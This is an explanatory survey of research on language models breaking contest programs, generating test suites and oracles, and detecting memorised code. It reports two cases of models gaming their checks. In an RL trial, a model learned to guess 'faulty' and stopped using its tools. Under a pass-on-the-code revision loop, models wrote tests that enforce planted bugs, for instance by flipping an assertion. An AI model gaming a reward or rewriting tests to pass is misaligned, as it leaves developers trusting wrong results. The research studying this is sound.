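On the hardest problems, both models broke programs more often than they solved problems, the reverse of what REFUTE suggested. Small differences mean little here, because the two measures cover slightly different sets of problems and up to ten of the broken programs can come from one problem. But the gap for GPT-5.2 in the bottom row is large. A likely reason is that a program for a very hard problem can contain an ordinary mistake, such as a number that grows too large for its variable, which a model can exploit without knowing how to solve the problem. Understanding the problem still helps. Gemini broke 59.72% of the programs for problems it had solved and 29.70% for problems it had not.

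More attempts help a great deal. On a random sample of 100 hard programs, Gemini broke 93 when it could make up to 100 attempts at each. This works because the judge can check every attempt automatically and keep the one that succeeds. A programmer without a reference solution would have to sort through the failed attempts by hand.

Cost is another obstacle. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, was the best value, but 20,000 attempts with it cost about one dollar per program. Xu and colleagues estimate that checking all of UOJ's roughly 100,000 yearly submissions this way would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

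The faults in the hard split were already known. To see whether models could find new ones, Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 programs that still had full marks after every earlier hack, mostly from problems with many past hacks. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap model, broke 269 of them (5.3%) in ten attempts per program, and over 10% with more attempts. They also tested a uniform random sample of 4,854 accepted programs, which better represents the whole site. Ten attempts per program exposed unreported faults in 200 of these, or 4.1%. The judge confirmed that the reference solutions still worked on the new inputs. Some affected students repaired their programs after an automatic notice from the site.

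### Scores from later models

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for newer models on the same two splits. GPT-5.5 did best, with 77.01% on the hard split, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 67.06%.

| Model | Results from | Easy split | Hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2026 | 31.11 | 20.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | October 2026 | 29.09 | 20.07 |
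| Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2026 | 12.11 | 8.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | June 2026 | 61.38 | 44.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | October 2026 | 77.04 | 67.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 78.71 | 77.01 |

The two sets of results can be compared because their methods are similar enough. All the scores in the table are for a single answer without tools. Deng and colleagues ran the same judging software with the same programs and reproduced their original outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in both sets, scored almost the same on the hard split each time.

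The newer prompt, unlike the older one, doesn't reveal that the program is faulty. The model must first decide whether the program is correct, and it loses the point if it accepts a faulty one. On the hard split, Claude Opus 4.8 offered a counterexample for only 75.3% of the programs, and about nine in ten of those counterexamples worked. Most of its misses were therefore programs it had judged correct. It might have scored higher with the older prompt, so the newer scores probably understate the progress since June.

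The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the extended reasoning setting. Opus 4.5 wrote about 1,600 tokens per hard program and Opus 4.8 about 53,600, which suggests that Opus 4.5 ran without extended reasoning.

Every program in UOJ-Bench's hacking task is faulty, so the task doesn't measure how often a model rejects correct programs. Deng and colleagues therefore built USACO-Judge, which has 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs, a third of which are correct. On the harder problems, GPT-5.5 broke 92% of the faulty programs but also rejected about 20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 88% and rejected about 32%. The judge can dismiss these false alarms because the proposed counterexamples don't work, but in everyday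 programming someone would have to look into each one.

### What tools and training add

Deng and colleagues also measured how much tools and training improved one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. One version answered directly. Another worked in a sandbox where it could run code and test its ideas, but it could not see the official tests, the validator or the reference solution. They then trained the sandbox version with reinforcement learning and named the result Arbiter. The table shows the percentage of faulty programs that each version broke.

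| Version | Both benchmarks together | UOJ-Bench hard split |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16.10 | 10.85 |
| Sandbox | 40.61 | 31.47 |
| Sandbox and training (Arbiter) | 62.67 | 50.66 |

Part of the gain from the sandbox may come from extra thinking, since on the hard split the model wrote about six times as much text with it as without it. But the ability to experiment probably matters too. Xu and colleagues had tried a simpler loop, in which GPT-OSS-120B made an attempt, was given the target program's output and tried again. Over ten rounds, this did no better than independent attempts. In the sandbox, a model can also write a slow but simple solution, for example, and compare it with the target on thousands of random inputs.

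Two of Arbiter's successes were against programs that had full marks on the official USACO tests. In one, Arbiter compared the program with a simple solution on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer, so it checked the running time. It found a leftover loop whose number of steps was the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. It then made an input with 200,000 identical cows, for which the correct answer was zero but the loop took 40 billion steps.

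The other program had to build a list of numbers that met certain conditions, such as a given minimum over part of the list. It stored each required minimum in a variable that started at zero, and later treated zero as meaning no requirement, even though zero was also a legal minimum. Arbiter's input required a list of one number with a minimum of zero. The program reported that no such list existed, although the list containing only 0 is valid. The official tests had missed this ordinary edge case.

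The training used 20,000 programs, 85% of them faulty. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for saying correctly whether a program was faulty. The reward rose, but the model's accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped using its tools. It had apparently learned that "faulty" was usually the right guess. In the final version, they gave most of the reward for evidence. When a program was faulty, the model received 0.05 points for saying so, 0.05 for writing a generator that ran, 0.10 for producing a legal input, 0.75 for producing an input that broke the program, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. When a program was correct, the model received the full point for accepting it.

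After this training, the model offered counterexamples for more of the faulty programs, and a larger share of those counterexamples worked. Arbiter still broke fewer programs than GPT-5.5 did without tools, but its output cost less than half a cent per program, compared with about 29 cents for GPT-5.5. Deng and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in the sandbox, so the results do not show how much tools would help the strongest models.

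### How many wrong programs pass existing test suites

The official tests for most contest problems are private, so researchers have built their own suites to evaluate and train models. Many of these suites are weak. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a well-known collection, are wrong. For CodeContests, another collection, 46% of the programs that pass its tests give right answers but are too slow for the human-written tests.

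Such percentages depend heavily on who wrote the programs. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. If 500 out of 1,000 programs are correct, 50 wrong ones also pass, so 9% of the passing programs are wrong. If only 50 are correct, 95 wrong ones pass, and 66% of the passing programs are wrong. The same suite can seem adequate for checking good programmers' code and be nearly useless for checking a weak model's solutions to hard problems.

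To build HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems with tests, He and colleagues had GPT-4o produce test inputs in several ways. The model wrote small inputs directly and wrote programs that generate random inputs within the stated limits. If a problem had only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, the model wrote a separate generator for each answer. It also came up with flawed solutions and wrote generators designed to make them fail. To get the expected outputs, the system ran up to eight human-written solutions and kept the results if two of them agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

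In the squares example, the slow program passed both the random inputs and the inputs that the model wrote directly, which had at most 20 heights. Only a generator aimed at a flawed solution produced the long descent.

HardTests shows the same pattern on a larger scale. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, wrote programs for the harder problems, only 8% of those that passed the directly written inputs were correct. Adding the random generators raised this to 48%, and adding the generators aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 56%. For TACO, an older test suite, the figure was 18%. HardTests had no such advantage on programs by human contestants, where an average of 79% of the programs that passed it were correct, compared with 81% for TACO. However, it wrongly rejected only 7% of the correct programs, compared with 19% for TACO.

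Weak tests also affect training, because developers use tests to decide which programs earn a reward. He and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, called HardTests. On 105 other problems, with ten attempts at each, the model solved 56% before training, 57% after training with TACO's tests and 65% after training with HardTests.

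### AutoCode

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has language models do the full job of a contest's problem setter, who must supply a validator and a checker as well as test inputs. The system builds each part in turn.

The system starts with the validator. The model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 that are illegal by a small margin, and then three candidate validators. The system keeps the candidate that sorts the most inputs correctly. The illegal inputs can be hard to spot. In one problem, the input is the width and height of a grid and a length K, the task is to find two perpendicular segments at least K long, and a solution is guaranteed to exist. For a 4 by 4 grid, K = 5 is legal because the two diagonals are perpendicular and each is about 5.66 long. K = 6 is within the stated range but illegal, because no segment in the grid is that long.

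The generator then produces test inputs in three ways. It lists small inputs exhaustively, makes random and extreme ones to provoke errors such as numeric overflow, and builds structures that force slow algorithms to do as much work as possible. The system discards everything the validator rejects, removes duplicates and picks a balanced set.

For the checker, the model writes 40 cases, each with an input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference output and the right verdict. The system again keeps the best of three candidates.

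Some problems are interactive: the program sends queries to the judge before it answers, as in a number-guessing game. For these, the system needs a program that acts as the judge. To choose one, the system makes mutants (altered versions) of the reference solution and picks the candidate judge that accepts the original and rejects the most mutants.

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoCode's tests with older suites on 7,538 problems, using 195,988 programs by human contestants, half of them correct. The table's figures are percentages, and its last two columns correspond to RejectLegal and 1 minus DetectFault from the first section.

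| Suite | Agreement with official verdicts | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9 | 46.3 | 7.7 |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9 | 31.6 | 8.6 |
| TACO | 80.7 | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| HardTests | 81.0 | 25.8 | 12.1 |
| AutoCode | 91.1 | 14.1 | 3.7 |

All five suites wrongly reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of these rejections to illegal inputs, which can crash a correct program. In their comparison, HardTests rejects 25.8% of correct programs, while He and colleagues found that it rejects 7% of correct human submissions to a different set of problems. Because the two figures differ so much, error rates from different studies are a poor basis for ranking suites.

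AutoCode's best-known figure, 98.7% agreement, comes from a separate test on 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones. It rejected 1.2% of correct programs and accepted 1.3% of wrong ones. On 14.4% of the problems, it misjudged at least one of the 33 submissions. This test used GPT-5 instead of the older o3, and language models wrote all the submissions, so the rise from 91.1% does not mean that AutoCode does better on harder problems.

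Removing any one of the generator's methods made little difference. AutoCode accepted 1.3% of wrong programs with all of its methods, 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs, and 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs. Without the inputs for slow programs it accepted 1.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The methods evidently catch many of the same wrong programs. The wording of the prompts mattered more for correct programs. Without the improved prompts, AutoCode rejected 2.9% of them instead of 1.2%.

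Another way to improve a suite is to add counterexamples to programs that it wrongly passes. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this for CodeContests+ and found about 6,000 cases of the suite giving a program the wrong verdict. The system first attacks its own validator and checker, for example with illegal inputs that the validator might let through, and repairs any weakness it finds. It then studies each targeted program, runs small experiments on it and writes an input to break it. Expert programmers examined 600 of the counterexamples and found that all were legal and broke their targets.

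### Faults that still escape

Slow programs remain harder to break than wrong ones. On UOJ-Bench's hard split, GPT-5.2 broke 66% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 42% of those that ran too long. To expose a slow program, an input usually has to be both very large and arranged to trigger the program's worst case. Problems with several right answers are also harder, because the target program's output has to be wrong, not just different from the reference output. Gemini broke 46% of the programs for ordinary problems and 28% of those for problems with a special checker.

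Sometimes the difficult part is writing the validator or checker. A problem may require its network to contain a route that visits every point exactly once, and checking this can be as hard as solving a contest problem. Shi, Yin and colleagues had human experts write or repair these tools in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for difficult problems.

Exposing other faults takes mathematics more than close reading of the code. Some programs compare long texts by their hashes, short numbers computed from the texts, and fail when two different texts have the same hash. UOJ-Bench leaves out problems that rely heavily on such methods. CodeHacker has a separate generator that uses known mathematical techniques to compute different texts with the same hash.

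Xu and colleagues also examined programs that Gemini failed to break in 100 attempts. Some used randomised shortcuts, which make it difficult even for an expert to construct a counterexample. Another program calculated with remainders after division by the prime number 998,244,353. It merged many links of a network into one, stored two totals for it and later divided one total by the other. The division fails if the divisor is a multiple of the prime. If the remainders were random, this would happen about once in a billion divisions, so blind testing has almost no chance of finding it. A UOJ user had nevertheless constructed an input that causes the failure.

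## Do generated tests check what the code should do or what it already does?

On a contest site, a trusted reference solution supplies the correct output, so a model only has to find the test input. Everyday code has no such reference, so whoever writes the test must also decide what the right result is. A model can pick the right edge case and still assert the wrong result. Testers call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour the oracle problem.

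Lang-14, a bug in Defects4J, is a small example. The method `StringUtils.equals`, from the Java library Apache Commons Lang, should report whether two pieces of text have the same content, even if they are stored as different types, such as the ordinary `String` and the editable `StringBuilder`. The faulty version ends with `return cs1.equals(cs2);`, which calls Java's built-in comparison. When the first text is a `String`, that comparison returns false for anything that isn't also a `String`, even if both contain "abc". The repaired version uses it only when both texts are strings, and otherwise compares their characters.

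*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* sets side by side what one model wrote from each version, with the same prompt template:

```java
// written from the repaired code
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// written from the faulty code
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

Both tests use an input that exposes the bug, but the second asserts the faulty result.

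The model may have taken its answer from the code in both tests, and been right once because the code was right. The pair of tests therefore doesn't establish that the model knew the right answer and was misled by the faulty code. To find out whether a model can work out the answer for itself, researchers have to hide the code, but most tools show it to the model. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, reports that 75% of the 20 methods it reviewed for generating oracles with language models put the program under test in the prompt, while 30% included a specification and 20% included documentation.

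### Tests that keep a bug in place

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests protect a bug. Programmers use regression tests to notice when a later change breaks something that used to work. The study took 145 pull requests (proposed changes, all of which the projects had accepted) from three Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The procedure had four steps:

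1. The researchers planted faults in and around the functions that each pull request changed, 60,780 faults in all.
2. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose when it saw the correct and the faulty function together.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the difference between the two. It wrote a test for the changed lines without ever seeing the correct version.
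4. The model ran its test and had up to six turns to revise it, until the test passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines.

The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests into four classes by the results. The last three columns are percentages of each project's tests.

| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
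| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

In every project, tests that required the faulty behavior outnumbered tests that revealed the fault, by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. In a SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test that requires this error. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that required faulty behavior expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed the fault.

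The revision loop in step 4 helps produce this result. If a model tests the faulty `StringUtils.equals` and correctly asserts true, the test fails. The model can change only the test, and the easiest change is to replace `assertTrue` with `assertFalse`. Any test that meets the loop's target passes on the faulty code, so it can be weak or fault-enforcing but never fault-revealing. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that were still failing when the turns ran out, which ordinary tools would have discarded. The lopsided ratio reflects the rule for accepting tests as well as the model's judgement. A run without the rule would separate the two effects, but Charoosaei and colleagues leave that to future work.

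They also followed 2,480 of the fault-enforcing tests through later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. At each pull request they planted the same fault in the current code and ran the test again. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault, and nearly all the others had dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. This is not very surprising, since nothing in the procedure would correct a wrong test. How often the project's own tests caught the fault is more informative, because a test that catches it contradicts the generated one. This happened at some later point for 36% of the generated tests in SciPy, but for only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

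Planted faults are often simpler than real ones, and a stronger model might notice more of them. But under the same acceptance rule, it would still have to drop or rewrite any test that exposed a fault.

### What changes when the model cannot see the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had studied the effect of faulty code on generated tests without that rule. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote solutions to short Python tasks from three public benchmarks. From the solutions that gave wrong answers, the researchers removed those with obvious faults and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, the faulty code alone, or both. They could revise a test only if it did not compile, so a test that compiled but failed on the faulty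 code stayed unchanged.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Detection fell to about 14% when the model first produced the faulty code and then wrote tests in the same conversation, as in an ordinary session with a coding assistant. When the prompt already contained the faulty code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not raise detection to the level reached with the description alone. On one benchmark, detection was 11 to 14 points higher with deliberately degraded descriptions and no code than with the full description and the faulty code.

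Tests written from the description alone caught more faults, probably because their assertions were right more often when they reached the faulty behaviour. Line coverage was nearly the same with and without the code, and the description-only tests often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others.

So faulty code does mislead models. But with a detection rate of 25%, the tests still missed three quarters of the faults when there was no code to mislead the models. Some of those tests will have left out the input that exposes the fault, and others will have included it but asserted the wrong answer.

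*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* isolates the second kind of failure. The same five models wrote tests with the faulty code in view. On average, their tests triggered about a third of the faults, meaning that some input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, but they detected only 1% to 2% of the faults. These rates are lower than those of Konstantinou and colleagues partly because the study selected harder faults. The researchers then hid the code and had the model rewrite the expected results for the triggering inputs from the task description.

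Hiding the faulty code from the model raised detection from about 2% to about 9% for test suites chosen to maximise mutation score, averaged over all combinations of model and benchmark. The best combination, GPT-5-mini on the benchmark BigCodeBench, rose from 1% to 29%. Across all combinations, the suites had triggered 32% of the faults, so hiding the code closed only about seven points of a 30-point gap between triggering and detection. On these figures, the faulty code explains only a minority of the missed detections. In most cases the model had a suitable input and a description of the task, with no faulty code in view, and still didn't write a test that caught the fault.

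However, the exact split needs confirmation. Detection rates did not change for suites chosen by line or branch coverage. The paper's explanation is that the new assertions left the inputs the same, but they also left the inputs the same in the mutation suites.

Models do much better when a developer has already written most of the test. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, on 36 real Java bugs from after the models were trained. They removed the assertions from the developers' bug-revealing tests and had the models fill them in.

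| What the model saw | Assertion compiled | Told faulty from repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished test only | 49% | 41% |
| Test and faulty method | 59% | 40% |
| Test and whole faulty class | 76% | 54% |

Much of the faulty code's benefit came from helping the models write assertions that compile. Among the assertions that compiled, the share that distinguished the two versions works out to 83% without the code, 68% with the faulty method and 70% with the whole class. This is consistent with the code sometimes misleading the models, although the extra assertions that compiled may have been for harder cases.

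An unfinished test also contains hints about the expected result. One from the HTML library jsoup copies a list of permitted elements, adds an attribute named `invalidAttribute` to the original, and stops just before an assertion about the copy. The reader can guess that the copy should not have changed.

### Oracles from written requirements

A test's expected results can come from a written requirement instead of the code. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this on ten Defects4J bugs from the same library as `StringUtils.equals`. They turned each repair into a plain-language requirement and asked five models to write Java code that computes the expected result. They gave the models the method's name and signature but not its code.

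DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five models, agreed with the researchers' oracle on 89% of the test cases, and Mistral-7B, the weakest, agreed on 66%. Four of the five agreed more closely with that oracle than with the program itself, as one would hope, since they had only the requirement to work from.

The results varied more between bugs than these averages suggest. Every model gave perfect results for a bug about time zones, while none could handle a rule that chooses a number's type by counting its digits. The models weren't shown the faulty code, so it could not have misled them. Vagueness doesn't explain the difference either, because ChatGPT, which the researchers used to rate the requirements, gave both the same scores for ambiguity and technical difficulty. Ma and Eisty suggest that it matters more how well a model's training data covers the subject and how specific the required behaviour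 is. If so, recall would partly explain the good results, but ten bugs from one famous library are too few to tell. The researchers also wrote the requirements after seeing the repairs, so a programmer's ordinary notes would probably leave more out.

### Checking a rule instead of an answer

A test can avoid part of the oracle problem by checking something weaker than the exact answer. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a rule, called a property, that must hold for every legal input. A library then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Here is such a test for a sorting function, using the Python library Hypothesis:

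```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_result_is_ordered(numbers):
    result = quicksort(numbers)
    for left, right in zip(result, result[1:]):
        assert left <= right
```

Hypothesis tries 100 lists by default, and these can be empty or contain duplicates or negative numbers. When a list breaks the rule, the library reduces it to a smaller list that still breaks it. The person writing the test doesn't have to work out the sorted form of any list.

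However, a rule may be too weak. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that a sorting function that loses some of the numbers would still pass this test. Similarly, one natural property of interval merging is that merging an already merged list changes nothing. This holds whether or not touching intervals should merge, so it cannot distinguish the textbook program from its twin.

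In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that finds properties by itself. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and used Claude Opus 4.1. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties, then writes and runs tests for them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the failure is a real bug or a false alarm, and revises the test only if it is a false alarm. Its instructions limit it to properties clearly supported by the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the function.

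The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that the model ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the top score, 18 were valid. These judgements are uncertain because the two reviewers often disagreed before settling on a verdict. The team sent five bugs to the maintainers, who merged fixes for three.

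One of the fixes was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Its `random.wald` function should never return a negative number but sometimes did, because it lost precision when subtracting nearly equal values. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, a transcript of that run, shows how the agent inferred the property from the documentation and existing tests, then searched for a counterexample.

Another of the five reports concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent tested whether the date always falls on a Sunday, and found years in which it did not when the function used the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ, but agreed that it was confusing. In a similar case, the agent expected the `LookupDict` class to behave like Python's built-in dictionary, on which it is based. The maintainer had explained in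 2022 that it was not meant to. The model's inference was reasonable in both cases, and faulty code had not misled it. The right answer depended on what the maintainers had decided, which a careful reader of the code could easily misjudge.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent a year later with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on ten large programs, including the machine-learning library PyTorch, the database PostgreSQL, the remote-login software OpenSSH and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which described bugs that other people had also reported after the training cutoff of the model that found them. Of the other 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response. Maintainers had fixed 23 of the bugs.

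Confirmation by maintainers is better evidence than the researchers' own verdicts in the earlier study. But the low number of rejections covers only the reports the researchers chose to file, so it doesn't show that false alarms have almost disappeared. The model can't have recalled reports of the 65 bugs, because nobody had written any, but it may have recognised familiar kinds of mistakes.

The agent drew the property from the documentation for 78% of the tests, which gave it a standard that did not depend on the code. Most of the bugs it found were wrong results, which a search for crashes would miss. On the compilers, two specialised tools found 23 and 4 crashes, and the agent found 4 others.

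Even a test of a good property catches a bug only if some input makes the property fail, and random inputs may never do so. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PBT-Bench to measure whether a model can find the property in the documentation and work out which inputs to generate. The benchmark contains 365 planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, which the default random inputs almost never trigger.

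### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Hiding the code keeps its faults out of the prompt, but a model that misread the task when writing the code may misread it again when writing the tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* gives an idea of how likely that is by checking whether separately written programs failed the same tests. Twelve models wrote the programs for 224 contest-style problems.

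Some overlap in failures would occur by chance. If two programs independently fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ tests out of *T*, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁ × *F*₂ ÷ *T*. If each fails 4 tests out of 20, that is 0.8. If they share three failures, those failures probably have a common cause.

The programs shared far more failures than this formula predicts. Programs from different models overlapped less than programs from the same model, but still much more than chance would explain. Some of the overlap may arise because some tests are harder for any program. To reduce this effect, the researchers analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. They also read some of the faulty programs and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying mistake.

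They then measured how much the overlap limits the benefit of letting several programs vote on each answer. With five programs, the average share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written independently also tended to fail on the same inputs.

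The study compared programs only with other programs, but the expected value in a test is also an answer to the same problem, so it is likely to reflect the same misreadings. If a model writes code that treats "between 1 and 10" as excluding 10, it may well write a test that does the same. The code and the test will then agree, but this is weak evidence that either is correct.

The results of Konstantinou and colleagues are consistent with this. When the models wrote tests from the description alone, in a fresh conversation, the tests still missed about three quarters of the faults. However, a test can also miss a fault because it never tries the right input, and the researchers did not compare how well models test their own code with how well they test other models' code. That comparison would show how much of the problem comes from shared mistakes. Until someone makes it, using a different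 model to write the tests is a reasonable precaution, but the overlap between models suggests it will only partly help.

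## How can memorised code be detected directly?

Much of the code in these experiments is public. The Java projects behind Defects4J have been online for years, along with the repairs and the developers' tests, so a model's test that catches one of those bugs may come partly from recall. Researchers can look for recall by searching the training data, comparing a model's output with a likely source, or changing the training data or the prompt.

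### Searching the training data

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training text, the Pile and the Stack, for the solutions to two early benchmarks of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. The search had three steps:

1. A program moved a window along each code file, one character at a time, and compared the text inside it with the benchmark's solution. This surface score depends on how many single-character edits separate the two texts.
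2. For each solution, the researchers kept the 500 closest matches and scored them again with Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos compares the structure of programs and ignores names and spacing.
3. They took the higher of the two scores, each of which runs from 0 to 100:

similarity = max(surface score, structure score)

Each score finds matches that the other misses. One matching program was almost identical to the solution, but most of it was commented out, so it scored 91 on surface similarity and 0 on structure. Another had the same structure as the solution but different names, and scored 79 on surface similarity and 93 on structure.

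Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen if its best match in the training data scored 100. By that standard, the Pile contained 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval ones. The Stack contained 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval ones, even though its makers had tried to filter both benchmarks out. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the tenth with the closest matches and 22% in the tenth with the most distant ones.

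Common problems tend to be easy as well as widely published, so StarCoderBase could do better on them without recalling any solutions. To check this, the researchers looked at models trained on the Pile, which generally did worse on the MBPP problems whose solutions were in the Stack than on the rest. So those problems were probably not easier, and StarCoderBase's advantage on them probably came from having seen the solutions.

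A match is still weak evidence that a model recalled any particular answer, because programmers often write the same code by convention. In the match that scored 79 and 93, the MBPP problem is to check whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the solution compares the length of the list with the length of the set of its values. The matching function made the same comparison to check a graph, and its author may never have seen the exercise. Unit tests are even more alike. `assert is_leap_year(1900) == False` probably appears in many public projects, and anyone who knows the leap-year rule could write it without having seen it.

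The search also requires access to the training data. Riddell and colleagues could study only models whose data was published, and the largest of these models had 16 billion weights. The developers of the leading models keep most of their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it.

### Comparing the output with a likely source

Researchers who don't have the training data can still compare a model's output with a public program that the model has probably seen. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 models. Its benchmark has 186 tasks, each based on a public GitHub repository. The median repository has about 7,400 lines of code. The model receives a written specification and an empty folder, has no network access, and must write the whole program. It solves the task only if the program passes every hidden test.

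Their measure, 12-gram containment, takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and asks how many also occur in the original repository:

containment = |G ∩ R| ÷ |G|

G is the collection of 12-token runs in the generated code, and R is the collection in the original, both counting every repeat.

If every word, number and symbol is a token, the leap-year function from the first section has 30 tokens and therefore 19 overlapping runs of 12 tokens. A model that copies the function exactly scores 19 ÷ 19, or 100%. If it renames `year` to `y` throughout, it scores 0%, because every run includes that name at least once. If the original is a calendar library with thousands of lines, a model that outputs only this function still scores 100%, because the formula divides by the size of the generated code.

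The table shows the results for one attempt per task.

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Eight others | 11% to 33% | 0 | 0 |

Convention probably can't explain the high scores. All 13 models worked from the same specifications, which fix many names and formats, but eight of them, including an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, never shared more than a third of their runs with the original. Whole files that match almost token for token were much more likely recited from memory.

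Recitation did not clearly help, though. For the three models with the most overlap, the solve rate on tasks above 50% overlap differed from the rate on their other tasks by −0.6, +9.6 and +5.3 percentage points. Each model had only 24 to 30 tasks above 50%, so differences of this size could easily be chance. A partial copy can also have high containment and still fail, as in the calendar library example, and the models usually wrote much less code than the original contained.

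Low overlap doesn't rule out recall either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its containment never exceeded 14.4%. It may have derived its programs from the specifications, or rebuilt memorised ones in its own style. It could even have copied a different public program that does the same job, which the measure would miss because it checks only one source. The method also can't assess a single short test, such as the leap-year assertion above, which has only seven tokens.

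### Comparing behaviour instead of text

To find remembered code that a model has rewritten, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared what programs do. They call a function functionally memorised if a model reproduces its behaviour in different words, and a similar model that did not train on it fails to. Their procedure was as follows:

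1. They took two saved versions of a model, one from before it trained on a certain collection of code (the reference) and one from after (the target).
2. They gave both versions the opening line of a function from that collection, with its name and parameters, and the code just before it. Each version wrote the rest.
3. A coding agent ran the original function and both completions on about ten inputs. It compared the returned values, errors, file changes and other effects.

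similarity = runs with identical behaviour ÷ all runs

A function counts as functionally memorised if the target's similarity is at least 0.8, the reference's is below 0.8, and the target's text differs enough from the original to have a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU measures shared runs of one to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 1.

One function in the training data contained fixed values for particular cities. The target, a version of the open model OLMo-3-32B, wrote a function that was organised differently from the original (BLEU score 0.26) but behaved the same on 80% of the inputs, while the reference's function matched on none. Those values can't be worked out from a function's opening line, so the target must have memorised them.

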